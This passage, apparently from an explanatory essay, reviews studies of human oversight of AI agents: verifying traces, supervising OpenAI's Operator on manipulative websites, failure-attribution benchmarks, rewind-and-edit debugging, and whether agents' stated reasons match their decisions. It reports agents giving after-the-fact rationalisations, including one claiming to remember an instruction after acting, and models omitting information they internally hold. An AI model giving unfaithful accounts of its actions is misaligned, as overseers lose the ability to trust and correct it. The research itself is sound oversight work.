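For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong, using the ordinary trace for some and the new display for others. They had about five minutes per answer.

The counts below follow from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

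| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants detected wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display, which would help someone who checks many answers a day. But they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

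The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so rechecking the answers they doubted would have caught some of their mistakes. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases, so they could no longer use their doubts to decide what to recheck.

Of the differences in speed, accuracy and confidence, only the rise in confidence about wrong answers had a 95 per cent confidence interval that excluded zero, and it barely did (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). The time saved could be due to chance, since these are small numbers and several answers came from the same people.

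One likely reason for the misplaced confidence is the green tick beside each requirement the agent was marked as having met. The researchers prepared these displays by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a tick. The tick looked like an independent check but came from the same source as the claim, much like the paper chart on the Royal Majesty. A program that checked the requirements independently might have worked better, though it would also make mistakes.

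### Watching while the agent works

Checking a finished trace is too late if the agent has already paid for something or given away personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether people could step in while an agent was using manipulative websites. They built 16 sites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. One site had a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing, and another added an extra item to the shopping cart.

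Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings they could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

On ten of the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. Some of the improvements were large. For example, 33 per cent of people working alone dealt properly with the ticked box, compared with 80 per cent of those supervising.

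Participants usually intervened at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They also looked closely when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Otherwise they mostly accepted what it did. They often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped a task that looked odd. Stopping was sensible even without a diagnosis, although participants in the experiment faced no penalty for leaving a task unfinished.

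Operator deserves some of the credit too. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervised runs went wrong most often on those same five sites. On one, which misled visitors into thinking they had to register, only 25 per cent of supervised attempts avoided the manipulation. If the recordings contained the same pauses, people were approving the wrong choice after the agent had handed them the decision at the right moment.

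Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags but later looked at the page again and thought the bags might be too small. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered no 66 per cent of the time when supervising and 59 per cent when working alone.

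The screen made this worse by showing the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent was doing something, and while they were guessing, they were not examining the web page. A finished trace stays still, but it has a similar gap because it records what the agent looked at and omits what it passed over.

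### Which agent, and which step?

When several agents work together, a developer needs to know which one made the mistake as well as when. This task is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the mistake to look for by imagining a correction. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

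$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

In the choir example, correcting the date at step 3 would have saved the run. So would correcting step 8, where an agent that took the hall's reply seriously could have checked the date, cancelled the minibus and booked another. Choosing the earliest such step is a convention, and that step isn't always the most useful one to fix. An agent that learned to question its assumptions at step 8 would catch many errors besides misread dates. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models explain each step that contributed to a failure and propose a better action for it.

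Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts in AI agents labelled them, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. To decide whether an agent had missed something on a website, for example, an expert had to visit the website. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they disagreed about some of these until they had discussed them. Often several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and the experts had to judge which mistake was serious enough to cause the failure. They judged this from the logs, so the labels are informed opinions about what a correction would have done.

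Judging whether a single step is right appears easier. *CatchBench* (2026) cites another dataset in which people labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the mistakes. It was best at identifying the responsible agent when it read the whole trace at once, and best at identifying the exact step when it read the trace one step at a time. Newer systems are much better at finding the mistakes.

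| System | Runs tested | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once (2025) | Average of short and long | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | Average of short and long | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 (2026) | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

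The figures for Opus 5 come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, did slightly better in long runs, finding the exact step 39.3 per cent of the time. The percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues tested only 28 long runs, so the difference between the two models is a single run. Random guessing finds the step about 19 per cent of the time in the short runs, which have ten steps at most, and 4 per cent in the long ones.

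GLM-5.2 found the exact step where the agent went wrong in 17.9 per cent of the runs when it simply read the whole trace, and in 52.7 per cent when it used DeFA, although Deng and colleagues were testing their own method. With DeFA, the model first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps and follows their effects forwards and their sources backwards. In the choir example, it could follow the date in the rejected permit application back to step 3.

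Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where DeFA found the exact step in up to 80.3 per cent of 300 runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted an error at a chosen step, and kept the runs that then failed. They therefore know the cause of each failure, which is a great advantage over asking experts to identify it. But inserting an error can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the faulty step was the last one with any written reasoning in 99.7 per cent of runs, so a program could find it without understanding the failure. The natural failures in Who&When are therefore a better guide to what a user can expect.

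On those, the best system here misidentifies the faulty step almost half the time. It is more useful for showing developers where to start reading, since it comes within three steps of the fault in 72 per cent of runs. Developers can also combine results from many failures. GPT-4o's attributions were unreliable for single runs, but taken together they correctly showed which agent in one system caused the most failures.

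### Rewinding, editing and running again

A suggestion that is right half the time is much more useful to someone who can test it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for such testing. It saves every agent's state before each message, so the user can go back to an earlier message, change it and let the agents continue from there. It keeps the original run beside the new one for comparison.

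The secretary could go back to step 3, replace "6 May" with "5 June" and run the rest again. If the hall now issues a permit, the date was very probably the problem. If the secretary suspects the hall's website, they can rerun step 7 unchanged to see whether it fails again. Reading the trace shows that the wrong date came before the rejection and could explain it, but rerunning with the right date tests whether that error was decisive.

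One rerun is weak evidence, because a language model may respond differently each time. Suppose the agents would succeed in one run out of five without an edit. A single success after an edit could easily be luck, but three in a row would happen by luck only $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent, of the time.

A successful edit may also repair a run without revealing what went wrong. Epperson and colleagues gave eight people 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. In one of the two tasks, agents had to find the 1977 Yankees player with the most walks and report his number of at-bats. Two of the eight people succeeded. One told the agents to sort a table before reading it, which suggests that the agents had been misreading it. The other told them to write code instead of searching the web, which avoided the original problem and so reveals little about where it was.

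Failed edits are even harder to interpret. One participant added an instruction in capital letters not to summarise the whole page, but the agents still did not do what was asked. The participant might have been right about the cause, and the agents might have ignored the edit. Both successful participants had changed messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues think later edits may have less effect because the model also receives all the earlier messages, which still conflict with the edit.

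The tool did not make errors easier to find. Six other people described what had gone wrong in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages, using the full tool for one and a version that could not rewind for the other. Their descriptions were equally good with either version. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. An automatic attribution tool could shorten that reading by suggesting where to rewind.

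Rewinding also can't undo what an agent has done in the outside world. If the secretary reran the trace from step 3, the first minibus would still be reserved, and the choir would have two. Somebody would have to cancel the first booking or run the test on a copy of the booking system. Although all the participants worked with language models, some gave the web-browsing agent several jobs in one message, which it was not built to handle. Ordinary users may not know this either, so the secretary might make the same mistake, see the rerun fail, and conclude that a correct diagnosis was wrong.

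### What the agent's stated reasons reveal

Reading the agent's reasons and believing them would be much quicker. Before testing human supervisors, Tang and colleagues recorded the reasons six agents gave for their actions on the same manipulative websites. Four had to write a reason before each action, Claude's computer-use agent gave its reasons by default, and Operator had to explain its steps after the task.

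The agents' reasons were sometimes informative. On the site with the ticked consent box, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that the box was already ticked and left it alone. If these notes are accurate, the agents needed an instruction to protect the user's data, and making the box more visible would not have helped.

In other cases, an agent's stated reasons did not make clear why it had resisted. All six agents resisted a site that used emotional language to promote a product, but GPT-4o said only that it had taken the first item at a reasonable price. It may have ignored the emotional language or not registered it at all. A developer could not tell from this explanation whether the agent would resist the next such site.

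Tang and colleagues warn that stated reasons may be rationalisations that don't match how the model reached its decision. A reason written before the action can at least influence it, because the model works from the text it has already produced. Operator gave its explanations after the task, and the OpenClaw agent claimed to remember Summer Yue's instruction after it had acted, so neither statement could have influenced what the agent did.

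Zheng and colleagues found evidence that a model's answer can omit information the model has. They had small language models read traces and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the faulty step from the models' internal activity. For a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe found the step in 47.6 per cent of short runs. When the researchers asked the model directly, it named the right step in at most 14.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that wrote the answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's direct answers to 30.2 per cent.

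The gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers trained the probes on labelled examples, so the probes could have learned where errors usually occur in this dataset, while the models had to answer without that help. The models were also diagnosing other agents' failures, not explaining their own actions. Even so, the result is a reason not to rule out a factor in an agent's decision just because the agent did not mention it.

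Tang and colleagues hope that training models to reason better step by step will make their stated reasons more trustworthy. They cite a method that produced more accurate reasoning with fewer invented facts. But an explanation can be factually accurate without being the reason the agent acted. For example, an agent could correctly write that a minibus is the cheapest option but have chosen it because it came first in the list.

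A user can test a stated reason in the same way as any other guess about the cause. If the agent says it chose a minibus for its price, the user can edit the search results so that this minibus costs more than the others, then rerun the step several times. If the agent keeps choosing the same minibus, price did not decide the choice. If it switches to the cheapest one each time, the stated reason was probably true. The secretary is unlikely to do this for a £10 difference, but a developer whose agent books hundreds of vehicles a week could.
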